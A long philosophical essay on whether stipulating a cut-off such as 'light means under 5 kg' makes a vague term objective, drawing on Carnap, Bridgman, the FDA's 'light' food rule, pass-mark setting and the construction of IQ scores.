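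Carnap's account of how temperature replaced "warm" is often the model for arguments like the one about bags. People first sorted things into warm and not warm, then judged one thing warmer than another, and finally assigned temperatures in degrees. The final replacement for "warm" is a whole scale, so someone with a thermometer can report that a room is at 19 degrees without deciding where "warm" begins. The same steps lead from "light" to "lighter than" and then to weight in kilograms. Defining "light" as under 5 kg goes from the scale back to a yes-or-no word, a step that is not in Carnap's example.

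Carnap's own explication of "confirms" illustrates the difference. He separated two things scientists might mean when they say that data confirm a hypothesis. P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) is its probability given that evidence.

E absolutely confirms H if and only if P(H | E) > t

E incrementally confirms H if and only if P(H | E) > P(H)

Suppose the cut-off for absolute confirmation, t, is 0.5. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 confirms it incrementally but not absolutely. Evidence that lowers another hypothesis's probability from 0.95 to 0.9 confirms it absolutely but not incrementally. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap could explain this absurd result by separating the two concepts, because some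 of the assumptions concern absolute confirmation and others concern incremental confirmation. Only absolute confirmation needs a cut-off, and choosing a value for t would not have removed the confusion between the two.

Carnap's method also allows several exact concepts to replace one vague one, each for its own purpose, and none of them is the correct one. Howard Stein, a philosopher of science, pointed out that we can't ask which is better in the language of any one of them. Once "light" means "under 5 kg", a 4.9 kg bag is light by definition. Anyone who doubts that 5 kg was a good choice has to express that doubt in other words, such as "easy to carry".

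### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. If a question concerns a concept people use outside science, he argued, laying down rules for an exact scientific concept does not answer it. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Carnap replied that philosophers state most of their problems in ordinary language, and that many of these problems arise only because that language is imprecise. Such problems were never real, so we lose nothing when a more exact language makes them disappear. He also denied that ordinary language has any special authority. It is an accident that we grew up with the language we have, and exact languages developed from it so gradually that any sharp line between the two would be arbitrary.

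That reply works when imprecision is the only problem. Suppose two travellers know that a bag weighs 6 kg and agree about who will carry it and how far, but still argue over whether it is light. If nothing else depends on the answer, they can report the weight and drop the word "light" without losing anything. But if they are arguing because one of them thinks the bag is too heavy for her grandmother to carry, defining "light" won't resolve that worry.

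*On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2017) argues that "changes the subject" is an unfair summary of Strawson, and that the existing replies do not undermine his full critique. The debate has since moved to conceptual engineering, which means assessing and improving the concepts we use. The philosopher Herman Cappelen defends it by arguing that people can stay on the same topic while the meanings of their words change. Another defence is that a new concept keeps the subject if it serves the same function as the old one. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (2021) finds both defences inadequate but argues that the objection matters less than it seems.

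McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, defend the more flexible view that what counts as keeping the topic depends on the context. This suits the case of the bag. An airline that redefines "light" has not changed the topic at a check-in desk, where everyone wants to know which bags will cost extra, but it has changed the topic for the grandmother.

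Someone may sharpen a word without changing the topic and still fail to solve the problem. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) treats this as a deeper worry than Strawson's original one, and offers an answer as part of a more pluralist picture of what conceptual engineering does. The travellers, for example, could agree that they are still discussing how light the luggage is, adopt the 5 kg rule, and be no closer to knowing whether the grandmother can manage a 6 kg bag.

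### Bridgman's identification of concepts with measurements

All of this assumes that "light" has a meaning apart from the test for it. The American physicist Percy Bridgman held a view that implies it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the work that won him the Nobel Prize in 1946 reached pressures nearly 100 times greater than anyone had achieved before. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure the pressures. He was also impressed by Einstein's discovery that we cannot say whether two distant events happen at the same time until we specify a procedure for judging it.

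In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the operations we use to measure it. This view became known as operationalism. If he was right, then once we define "light" by a reading on a scale, there is no further question about whether the definition captures lightness.

Bridgman held that different measuring operations define different concepts, which strictly should have different names. We measure a table with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the Moon by timing a light signal there and back, so he counted these as two concepts of length. He allowed scientists to keep one name for convenience, provided that the two procedures give the same results, within experimental error, wherever both can be used.

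"Weighs less than 5 kg" also covers more than one procedure. A spring scale measures how hard gravity pulls on the bag, while a balance compares the bag with standard weights. The two agree on Earth, but on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a spring scale calibrated for Earth would read about 1 kg for a 6 kg bag, and a balance would still read 6 kg. The bag would count as light only by the spring scale, so a strict operationalist who wanted a definition for both places would have to specify the procedure.

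Hempel objected that if every measuring procedure defines its own concept, there will be endless concepts of length, temperature and everything else. He thought science should instead move towards a simple, unified account of nature, and that scientists need to be free to revise their procedures as their theories improve. Bridgman was less confident that nature was so unified. He thought scientists had to demonstrate that two procedures measure the same thing, and that agreement between their results did not quite prove it.

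Donald Gillies raised a problem that matters more for cut-offs. A procedure that defines a concept is automatically valid, so there is no point in asking whether it measures what we wanted. If "weight" meant what an airport's scales show, the scales could not be wrong, even if they all read 20% low. We can call them faulty only because we mean something more by "weight" than their readings. The claim that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure has the same problem.

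In 1938 Bridgman conceded that his statement about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Operational definitions survived in psychology in a more modest form. Edward Tolman, for example, measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. Later psychologists treated such definitions as provisional tools that they could check against other evidence. On this view, a 5 kg rule can be a useful test for lightness, but we can still ask how good a test it is.

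### The American rule for "light" food

United States law stipulates what "light" means on food labels. In 1990 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to define the term unless the agency found it misleading. The definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nutrient content claims for "light" or "lite"*, took effect in 1994 and was still in force in June 2026. Most of it compares a product with a "reference food", such as the same company's regular version.

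| Kind of food | What the label "light" requires |
|---|---|
| Gets 50% or more of its calories from fat | At least 50% less fat than the reference food |
| Gets less than 50% of its calories from fat | At least one-third fewer calories, or at least 50% less fat |
| Has a reference food with no more than 40 calories and 3 g of fat | At least 50% less sodium |
| Ready meal or main dish | Meets a separate definition of "low fat" or "low calorie", and the label explains which |

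The first three rows compare equal amounts of the two foods. The regulation's example is a cheesecake with 200 calories and 4 g of fat per serving, compared with 300 calories and 8 g for the regular one, so it has one-third fewer calories and half the fat. Fat has about 9 calories per gram, so it supplies less than a quarter of the calories in each cake, and either reduction alone would have been enough.

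Before the FDA could choose any numbers, it had to choose which meaning of "light" to define. *Food Labeling* (1993), which sets out the agency's reasons, notes that manufacturers had used the word for foods low in calories, fat, sugar or sodium, for foods light in weight, texture or colour, and for thin liquids. Some commenters on the proposal said the word was marketing puffery with no meaning to define. In Sorensen's terms, the FDA first resolved an ambiguity, which any speaker may do, and then drew exact lines that nobody could claim were already part of the word's meaning.

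The rule does fairly well on similarity. Surveys submitted to the FDA suggested that shoppers expected "light" foods to have less fat or fewer calories, and in one of them 78% took the word, when applied to fat, to mean a reduction of at least half. The University of Michigan carried out that survey, but a commenter on the proposal sponsored it. Another comment cited a survey in which 46% thought "light" foods should have almost no fat or none, though the FDA read those results as more mixed. Unlike the 5 kg definition, the rule also keeps the comparison class as part of the definition. On Graff's analysis, "light" means significantly less than is typical. The FDA let the reference food stand for what is typical and fixed "significantly" at a half or a third.

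A laboratory can measure fat and count calories, but whether a food counts as light still depends on the choice of reference food, for which the regulations have further rules. The requirement also changes abruptly at 50% of calories from fat. A product with a third fewer calories than its reference food and only slightly less fat may be labelled light if it gets 49% of its calories from fat, but not if it gets 51%.

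The FDA defended its numbers mainly as useful. It had set the threshold for "reduced" fat at 25% and wanted a higher one for "light", because the word sold food so well that it expected companies to improve their recipes to earn it. It had also seen that a definition could be too strict, since very few foods carried the claim "reduced sodium" when that required a 75% cut. For calories it kept the one-third figure it had used for "reduced calorie" since 1980. It reasoned that nearly all foods contain calories but only about half contain fat, so a smaller calorie cut in each food would have a comparable effect on the whole diet. The FDA could not test these predictions about manufacturers and diets in the 1993 document.

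The FDA treated simplicity as the least important consideration, as Carnap does. Several commenters asked for a single percentage that shoppers could remember, but the FDA chose different figures for fat and calories. It did drop its plan to require cuts in both fat and calories for fatty foods, after hearing that makers of ice-cream bars could not do this without losing their customers.

The rule settled which packages may carry the word "light", but it left out several things people had used the word to mean. Reducing sugar does not qualify a food unless its calories also fall far enough. If a food is light in colour or texture, the label must say so next to the claim, unless common use has already made "light" part of the food's name, as with light brown sugar. And outside the special rule for meals, "light" does not mean low in fat. A cheese with 10 g of fat per serving can be "light"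 if its reference food has 20 g, while a regular product with 4 g does not qualify just because it has so little fat.

### What the person asking wanted to know

Suppose a shopper asks whether a cheesecake is light because she wants one with much less fat than usual. If it is labelled "light" and listed as having half the fat, she has her answer, since almost anyone would clearly count half as "much less". The stipulation has not changed the subject, because the FDA chose to define something close to what she wanted to know.

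A cheesecake with 40% less fat is a harder case. The manufacturer isn't allowed to call it light because of its fat content, but that doesn't show that 40% falls short of what "light" ordinarily means, since ordinary usage sets no figure. The shopper does better to ask how much less fat the cake has and whether that is enough for her diet, and the percentage is more useful to her than the word. Like Carnap's two concepts of confirmation, these questions replace one that had no answer with ones that can be answered.

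Her husband, who is trying to lose weight, asks whether he can eat a slice every evening. Answering "Yes, it's light" would change the subject, because he is asking about his diet, and the rule compares cheesecakes only with each other.

Anyone who relies on the third premise therefore has to say what people wanted to know when they asked whether the bag was light. The definition gives them the answer if they wanted to know whether the bag would pass an airline's 5 kg limit. If they wanted to know whether they could carry it comfortably, the definition helps only so far as they find bags under 5 kg comfortable to carry.

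## What the scale contributes and who chooses the number

The argument is right that weight is objective (premise 2) and that, under the stipulation, only weight decides whether a bag is light (premise 4). But line 5 misleadingly suggests that the cut-off made lightness objective. The objectivity comes from the scale, which already put bags in an agreed order, and the cut-off adds a decision about which weights to call light.

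### How a balance produces a scale

Carnap and Hempel distinguished concepts that classify ("light"), compare ("lighter than") and measure ("weight in kilograms"). *Quantity and Quality* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) keeps the distinction but warns that some of philosophers' original claims for it no longer seem accurate or defensible. The distinction works well for weight, because anyone with a balance can check each step from comparing to measuring.

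A balance is a beam with a pan at each end. If bag A is in one pan and bag B in the other, A is heavier when its pan sinks, and the bags are equally heavy when the beam stays level. The result doesn't depend on who loads the pans or what they hope to find. Whenever A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, A is also heavier than C, so we can order any collection of bags from lightest to heaviest. Football results can't always be used to order teams this way, because a team can beat a second team that beat a third, and still lose to the third.

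An order is not yet a scale. We could number three bags 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 10 and 1,000, and either way the heavier bag would have the higher number. To say that one bag is twice as heavy as another, we need something we can do with bags that corresponds to adding numbers. On a balance, we can put two objects on the same pan. When we do, we find that:

- adding an object to a pan always makes its load heavier;
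- the order in which we load a pan makes no difference;
- if two loads balance, they still balance after we add equally heavy objects to both;
- enough copies of any object, however light, will outweigh any other object.

We choose a unit, say a 1 kg brass weight, and make copies that balance it. A bag that balances five copies weighs 5 kg. If a bag is heavier than four copies but lighter than five, we make ten equal small weights that together balance one copy, and count each as 0.1 kg. A bag that balances four copies and eight small weights weighs 4.8 kg.

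We can add these numbers because equally heavy objects can replace one another on a pan. If one bag balances two brass weights and another balances three, the two bags together balance five:

weight(A and B together) = weight(A) + weight(B)

That weights add when objects are combined is a discovery about weight, and the same rule fails for some other quantities. A litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes slightly less than two litres, and combining two jugs of water at 20 degrees does not make water at 40 degrees.

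The unit is the only thing we were free to choose. Suppose somebody else follows the same procedure but gives the brass weight the number k instead of 1. Ten small weights balance the brass weight, so each of them must get k/10, and a bag that balances 48 of them must get 4.8k. With smaller and smaller weights, we can extend this to every bag:

number on the other scale = k × number on our scale

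For pounds, k is about 2.2. The numbers differ, but a 6 kg bag is twice as heavy as a 3 kg bag in either unit.

Real balances fall short of this ideal. A cheap one may stay level when comparing bags of 5.00 kg and 5.01 kg, or 5.01 kg and 5.02 kg, but tip when comparing bags of 5.00 kg and 5.02 kg. A better balance detects smaller differences, and nobody concludes from the cheap one's limits that bags have no definite weight.

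### Why the scale does not favour 5 kg

Suppose we match every weight with the weight 1.2 times as great, so that 5 kg goes with 6 kg and 10 kg goes with 12 kg. Every comparison and sum that holds for the original weights also holds for the matched ones. So anything a balance can show about the place of 5 kg among the other weights is also true of 6 kg. Only zero, the weight of an empty pan, is matched with itself.

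A cut-off of 5 kg seems natural partly because we are measuring in kilograms. Someone who thought in pounds would be more likely to pick 10 lb or 12 lb, which are about 4.5 kg and 5.4 kg.

"This bag weighs 4.8 kg" is therefore objective in a way that "bags stop being light at 5 kg" is not. We find the bag's weight by comparing it with a standard weight, but someone has to decide that 5 kg is the cut-off, and any reason for that choice has to come from something other than the scale.

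### When a cut-off has reasons behind it

Sometimes there is a point at which something changes abruptly, as with the shelf that collapses under 5 kg. If we load a steel cable 1 kg at a time, each kilogram stretches it a little until, at perhaps 500 kg, it snaps. People with different purposes would all find the same breaking load.

The manufacturer chooses the limit printed on the cable's label. Cables from the same factory may break at 480 kg or 510 kg, and they wear with use, so the manufacturer might print 100 kg. The margin needed depends on what a failure would do, so a cable that carries passengers needs a larger margin than one that carries gravel.

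People can also mistake a gradual change for an abrupt one. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) gives an example from toxicology. The proportion of animals a poison kills rises gradually with the dose, because individual animals differ in how much they can survive. Toxicologists nevertheless used to speak of a "minimal lethal dose", as if one dose would kill all or most animals of a species and a slightly smaller one would kill none. In 1927 J. W. Trevan pointed out that anyone used to estimating toxicity knew this was false. Toxicologists now often quote the dose that kills half the animals, a proportion chosen by convention.

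A goal can supply a cut-off even where the quantity changes smoothly. Elliot Temple, who writes about the theory of knowledge, uses the word "breakpoints" for values at which a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind, typically between achieving a goal and failing. A price of $100 rules out a purchase for someone with a budget of $20 but not $200. A family that needs four bedrooms can reject a three-bedroom house however large its garden is. Temple prefers this kind of reasoning to adding up weighted scores for the garden, kitchen and bedrooms, because he thinks such features generally have no common unit.

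One of Temple's critics replied that treating a consideration as decisive is a hidden form of weighting. Since Temple accepts that any judgement might be mistaken, the critic argued, "decisive" must mean that the consideration's likelihood has passed some chosen mark, such as 90% or 99%. The critic added that several houses may pass every test, and a buyer can then sensibly choose the one with a swimming pool. Temple answered that goals and budgets already include thresholds, and that when several options would achieve the goal, it is usually not worth optimising further.

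Each of them is right about some cases. Temple's house-hunter also wants a commute of under 15 minutes. If she would accept 16 minutes for a house that cost $50,000 less, she is trading time against money, and the 15-minute limit hides the trade. But if she has to collect a child from a nursery that closes 15 minutes after she leaves work, a 16-minute commute would get her there too late. We can tell these cases apart by asking what would happen just beyond the limit.

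Suppose each of an airline's lockers can hold eight bags and support 40 kg. A limit of 5 kg per bag guarantees that no locker is overloaded, while a limit of 6 kg would allow a load of 48 kg. The airline therefore has a reason for choosing 5 kg, although it could instead have limited the total weight in each locker, which would allow a 6 kg bag beside a 4 kg one.

Often little changes just beyond a cut-off. Glass says that American written driving tests usually required about 90% correct answers, and he saw little reason to think the roads would become less safe if the tests allowed two or three times as many mistakes. A licensing office still needs some pass mark, just as a country needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but that need doesn't justify choosing 90% over 85%.

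### Rudner on how much evidence is enough

Scientists also have to draw a line when they decide whether they have enough evidence to accept a hypothesis. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they cannot do this without making ethical judgements. Uygun Tunç and Tunç discuss his argument in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (2025).

1. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
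2. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.
4. So accepting a hypothesis involves an ethical judgement.

A standard calculation from decision theory shows how the cost of a mistake can determine the threshold. Let p be the probability that a new drug is harmless. Let H be the cost of approving it if it is harmful, and W the cost of withholding it if it is harmless. Approving the drug has an expected cost of (1 − p)H, and withholding it has an expected cost of pW. Approval is the better choice when

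p > H / (H + W)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If approving a harmful drug is 99 times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 0.99. Laboratory evidence about the drug can change p, but we can't use it to decide how to compare an injured patient with an untreated one.

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument with the example of dioxin, a chemical that toxicologists tested on animals to see whether it caused cancer. When they analyse such an experiment, they choose a threshold that sets the risk of reporting an increase in cancer that is not real. A false alarm of this kind could burden industry with needless regulation, but lowering the risk of one makes toxicologists more likely to miss a real increase, which could harm the public. Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh these consequences when they choose the threshold.

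Some philosophers deny that scientists have to make this choice. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists do not accept or reject hypotheses, which would leave the decision to whoever has to act. On that view, the scientist's job is more like reading a scale than deciding what counts as light. Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but he distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it.

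Uygun Tunç and Tunç defend the thresholds themselves. Particle physicists demand far stronger statistical evidence than psychologists do, which they attribute to differences in typical sample sizes and in the proportion of tested hypotheses that are likely to be true. They say both fields use the same methods for estimating error, so the different thresholds don't show that each field has picked a number to suit itself. They also argue that shared thresholds let scientists compare and combine studies, which would be much harder if every hypothesis had its own.

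Uygun Tunç and Tunç add that ethical values cannot justify an exact figure either. Suppose researchers testing whether a drug increases the risk of breast cancer relax the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.09 because they worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. They still cannot explain why a p-value of 0.0899 should count as evidence of danger when 0.0901 does not. Uygun Tunç and Tunç recognise this as the sorites paradox and point out that a distinction can be real even if its border is blurred.

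That objection does little to weaken Rudner's argument, because he claimed that the seriousness of a mistake affects how much evidence we need, not that it determines an exact threshold. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also concede that scientific considerations alone cannot justify one exact value. They believe that each field has a best balance between making discoveries and avoiding errors, and that a conventional threshold only has to come close to achieving it. But to find that balance, somebody has to decide how many false reports are worth accepting for each extra discovery. Neither side thinks that the data alone determine the threshold, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç would rely on science's own values to set it, while Rudner and Douglas would bring in ethical ones.

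### Glass and Popham on pass marks

The best-known dispute about whether cut-offs are arbitrary concerned school tests. In the 1970s, American states including Oregon and New Jersey were introducing tests of "minimal competence" for high-school students, and somebody had to decide what score counted as competent. Gene Glass, an educational researcher at the University of Colorado, argued in a 1976 monograph, which became a journal article in 1978, that any choice would be arbitrary. He wrote that every attempt he knew of was either "blatantly arbitrary" or derived from "a set of arbitrary premises".

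One of his objections was that a percentage means little until we know how hard the questions are. In one reading test, children had to mark the word an adult read aloud. Among second graders, 88% marked "girl" correctly but only 56% marked "firm" correctly, although both questions tested the same spelling pattern. A standard of eight correct out of ten would be easy to reach with questions like "girl" and hard with questions like "firm".

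Glass also doubts that a minimum exists. If someone names the slowest typing speed at which a person can work as a secretary, he expects that a slower typist has kept her job. The same goes for the lowest reading level at which someone can succeed as a parent.

Glass accepted that a test could have a threshold like a cable's breaking load. If scoring above a certain point brought pupils no further benefit in whatever the teaching was for, it would make sense to stop teaching them at that point. He thought such an abrupt cut-off was unlikely. In one attempt to find the best score, James Block taught algebra to 91 eighth-grade pupils, some of whom had to reach 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% on a test. The 95% group learned most, but the 85% group liked algebra best. To choose between those two scores, a school would have to decide how much weight to give learning and enjoyment, and weighting them equally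 is as much a choice as giving learning double weight.

Glass recommended judging whether performance was getting better or worse rather than whether it was good or bad. In Carnap and Hempel's terms, he wanted to keep the comparative concept and drop the classifying one. He admitted that this only postpones the problem, since a school board watching for falling scores must still decide how large a fall requires action. But he thought the change worthwhile because people agree more readily about whether scores have improved than about whether they are good.

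James Popham, who had done much to popularise performance standards, replied in the same journal. According to Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), Popham's central point was that setting a standard requires judgement but need not be capricious. Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2022) traces "arbitrary" to the Latin for "judge" and explains that it first described decisions left to a judge's expert discretion but now also covers decisions made on a whim, so both men could use the word correctly. Popham accepted that pass marks were arbitrary in the older sense but denied that they had to be so in the newer one.

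Popham's distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer Glass. A panel can have excellent reasons for putting a pass mark somewhere between 60% and 75% but no reason to prefer 68% to 67%. Shepard similarly argues that setting a standard carefully does not refute Glass, because students just above and just below the line will be almost indistinguishable.

Popham and others also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. In *Cut scores and democracy*, the historian Sherman Dorn interprets them as justifying cut-offs by their consequences, though he is not certain that this is fair to them. He objects to the idea that a pass mark needs no sound basis so long as it frightens schools into improving, because that would be reforming a public institution by deception. Before accepting that a flawed standard is better than none, Shepard wants evidence that somebody will have to sort people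 into passes and fails anyway, and that the benefits outweigh the harm of sorting some of them wrongly. A board that licenses surgeons can meet her first condition, because it has to say yes or no to each candidate. Someone who wants to know whether a school's teaching has improved doesn't need a pass mark, because they can look at all the scores.

### How a panel sets a pass mark

Boards that do need a pass mark usually ask a panel of experts to recommend one. Early specialists tended to treat this as a search for a right answer that already existed, much as epistemicists think that "light" has a hidden boundary. In his 1996 training module *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek describes how a growing number of specialists gave up that idea. His own definition requires only that the panel properly follow a rational set of rules, and he compares it to due process in law. A pass mark set this way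 has the procedural objectivity that Douglas describes.

The most widely used procedure in Cizek's survey came from William Angoff, who suggested it in a footnote in 1971. It has the following steps.

1. The organisers recruit judges who know the subject and the people taking the test.
2. The judges discuss what a minimally acceptable candidate would be like, meaning someone who only just deserves to pass.
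3. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly.
4. Each judge's estimates add up to the score that he or she would expect from that candidate.
5. The average of the judges' totals is the recommended pass mark.

In many versions, the judges make a second set of estimates after seeing one another's first estimates and sometimes how real candidates did on each question. The invented example below has three judges and five questions.

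| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The average total is about 3.4, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. Judge B alone would have required three, and Judge C all five. The arithmetic is exact and anyone can check it, but its inputs are the judges' opinions about an imaginary person.

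In Cizek's larger example, 13 judges rated ten questions twice. Their individual pass marks ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second. The second-round average was 73.8%, so a candidate needed eight correct answers out of ten to pass. On one question, a judge still expected 40 out of 100 borderline candidates to answer correctly, while another expected 90.

The range may have narrowed in the second round only because judges moved towards the rest of the group, so the narrowing does not show that they were getting closer to the truth. Research that Cizek cites suggests that discussion can polarise people who already lean one way, especially on subjective questions, so it does not reliably produce agreement.

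Averages hide some of this disagreement. Shepard reports that when researchers compared panels using the same method, the panels' averages were often similar. But in the studies that reported how individual judges varied, judges on the same panel differed considerably. Two panels may therefore recommend nearly the same pass mark even though many of their members would have chosen quite different ones.

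Changing the method can make a larger difference than changing the panel. In a 1976 study by Barbara Andrew and James Hecht, the same eight judges set a pass mark for a 180-question professional examination by two methods. In Leo Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the answers that a barely passing candidate would recognise as wrong and assume the candidate guesses among the rest. In Robert Ebel's method, they sort questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate a success rate for each group. Nedelsky's method gave a pass mark of 46% and Ebel's 69%.

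Assuming that scores followed a bell curve with an average of 50%, Glass calculated that 63% of candidates would pass under Nedelsky's method and 7% under Ebel's. Those figures depend on his assumptions, but Shepard cites a later study of general surgery candidates in which 23% failed under Nedelsky's method and 46% under a variant of Ebel's.

Nedelsky's arithmetic is part of the explanation. The probability of a correct answer is 1 if a candidate can rule out all the wrong answers, but drops to 0.5 if one remains. A judge who thinks the true figure is 0.8 cannot record that. Because judges are reluctant to claim that every borderline candidate will get a question right, the pass mark tends to be low.

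Ronald Hambleton, another specialist, argued that such differences do not make the methods invalid, because each defines competence differently. This resembles Bridgman's view that different measuring operations define different concepts. Shepard replied that the people who use the results cannot see the different definitions. If two methods are both said to identify "minimal competence", they should give similar results, and if they measure different things, they should have different names.

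In 1993 a report for the National Academy of Education examined the use of the Angoff method in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils, and called the method "fundamentally flawed" for that purpose. The report presented some evidence that judges could not form a stable idea of a borderline pupil. Cizek noted three years later that few researchers had tested this claim. Shepard had preferred Angoff's method to its rivals because it is so simple that judges can tell they are "pulling the probabilities from thin air", whereas a complicated formula can give a false impression of scientific precision.

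Even then, the panel only recommends a figure, and whoever has the authority to set the standard may change it. Shepard describes how the committee for a national examination in landscape architecture switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's to pass more candidates. In Georgia, officials set a pass mark for new teachers at the least a teacher could know, then lowered it further to allow for measurement error. The state was short of teachers, and when too few candidates passed, officials replaced the standard with one that passed roughly the number they needed.

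Shepard does not regard such considerations as cheating. She thinks there is usually a wide range of scores at which it is unclear whether a candidate is competent, and that within this range the sensible approach is to discuss openly what proportion of candidates should pass.

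## Intelligence, IQ scores and the line at 70

The sixth premise is that what works for lightness also works for intelligence. A 5 kg rule only requires choosing a number, because weighing already puts the bags in order. But intelligence includes reasoning, memory, vocabulary, speed of learning and more, and one person may be ahead of another in one of these and behind in a different one. Someone therefore has to decide how to combine these abilities before anyone can set a cut-off.

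### One cut-off, different winners

Suppose two people, A and B, take a verbal test and a spatial test, each marked out of 100. A scores 90 and 40, and B scores 60 and 65. A school admits anyone whose weighted average is at least 63.

| Weight on verbal, spatial | A's average | B's average | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 65 | 62.5 | Only A |
| 0.43, 0.57 | 61.5 | 62.85 | Neither |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 60 | 63 | Only B |

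The cut-off and the test papers are the same in every row, so who gets in and who is ahead dep end only on the weights. A leads if the verbal test counts for more than about 45% of the total, and B leads if it counts for less. With bags, by contrast, moving the cut-off never changes which of two is lighter.

Even if everyone accepts equal weights, the result depends on how hard the questions are. With easier questions on the spatial test, A might have scored 45 on it and B 80. B would still be ahead on spatial ability and A on verbal ability, but B would now have the higher average, 70 against 67.5.

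### What voting theory shows about "more intelligent"

Philosophers call words like "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent" multidimensional, because whether they apply depends on several things. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) compares combining these dimensions to combining votes. An election needs a rule for combining the voters' rankings of the candidates into a single result. Similarly, ranking people by overall intelligence requires a rule for combining their rankings on each ability.

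The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some reasonable demands on such a rule cannot all be met. Suppose that we know only the order of the people on each ability, not how far apart they are, and that there are at least three people. We might want a rule with these features:

- it produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the separate abilities;
- anyone who is ahead of another person on every ability is ahead of that person overall;
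- the overall order of two people depends only on how those two did;
- no single ability settles the overall order whenever two people differ on it.

Arrow's theorem implies that no rule has all four. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that at least one of Arrow's assumptions must be wrong for most words like "intelligent". They reject the alternative, that such words are incoherent, because people use them successfully all the time.

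One option is to give up consistency and rank one person above another if they are ahead on most abilities. Suppose the order from highest to lowest is Ana, Ben, Cleo on verbal ability; Ben, Cleo, Ana on spatial ability; and Cleo, Ana, Ben on memory. Ana is then ahead of Ben on two abilities, Ben is ahead of Cleo on two, and Cleo is ahead of Ana on two. This is a cycle with no top or bottom, so there is nowhere to put a cut-off.

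Another option is to rank one person above another only if she is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. This rule never produces a circle, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that our comparisons have such large gaps.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to drop the assumption that we know only how people rank on each ability. If we can say how far apart two people are on verbal ability, and compare that gap with a gap on spatial ability, infinitely many weighted averages satisfy all four demands, and the meaning of "intelligent" does not favour any of them. They therefore think it plausible that comparisons such as "more intelligent than" are often vague themselves.

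On Kennedy's analysis, "light" is vague because the standard, s, is vague. "Intelligent" is vague for that reason too, but also because there is no settled way to combine the dimensions that s is supposed to apply to. Stipulating a value for s removes only the first kind of vagueness.

The linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed that "intelligent" works by counting instead of averaging, so that a person is intelligent if she reaches the required level on enough abilities. If the required level is 60 on each test, A reaches it once and B twice. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that counting fails for comparisons, because two people can reach the required level on the same abilities even though one is better at everything. Counting also needs more stipulations than averaging, since somebody must set a level for each ability and decide how many abilities are enough.

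Another difficulty is that different dimensions may call for different kinds of scale. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) argues that combining them seems impossible only if we take too restrictive a view of measurement, and that a more flexible view allows many ways of doing it. This would not settle which of those ways is correct.

### How psychologists construct an IQ score

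Intelligence tests deal with this problem by building in weights. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews the history of these tests before proposing a new measure. The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern test in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, and he compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age.

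William Stern introduced the "quotient" in "intelligence quotient" in 1912. He divided a child's mental age, as estimated by the test, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a 10-year-old who performed like a typical 12-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since abandoned mental age, which never made sense for adults. Today they construct an IQ score roughly as follows.

1. The designers choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.
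2. They give the test to a large sample of people, called the norm group.
3. They work out what share of the norm group of the same age falls below each raw score.
4. They convert that share into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15.

The last step uses the formula

IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average that leaves the right share of the curve below it.

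| Share of the norm group with a lower score | z | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | −2 | 70 |
| 16% | −1 | 85 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 84% | 1 | 115 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 130 |

An IQ score therefore shows a person's rank. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because IQ, unlike weight, has no meaningful zero and there is no procedure for adding two people's intelligence. The bell shape also comes from the conversion, so a 10-point gap near the bottom need not be the same difference in ability as a 10-point gap near the middle.

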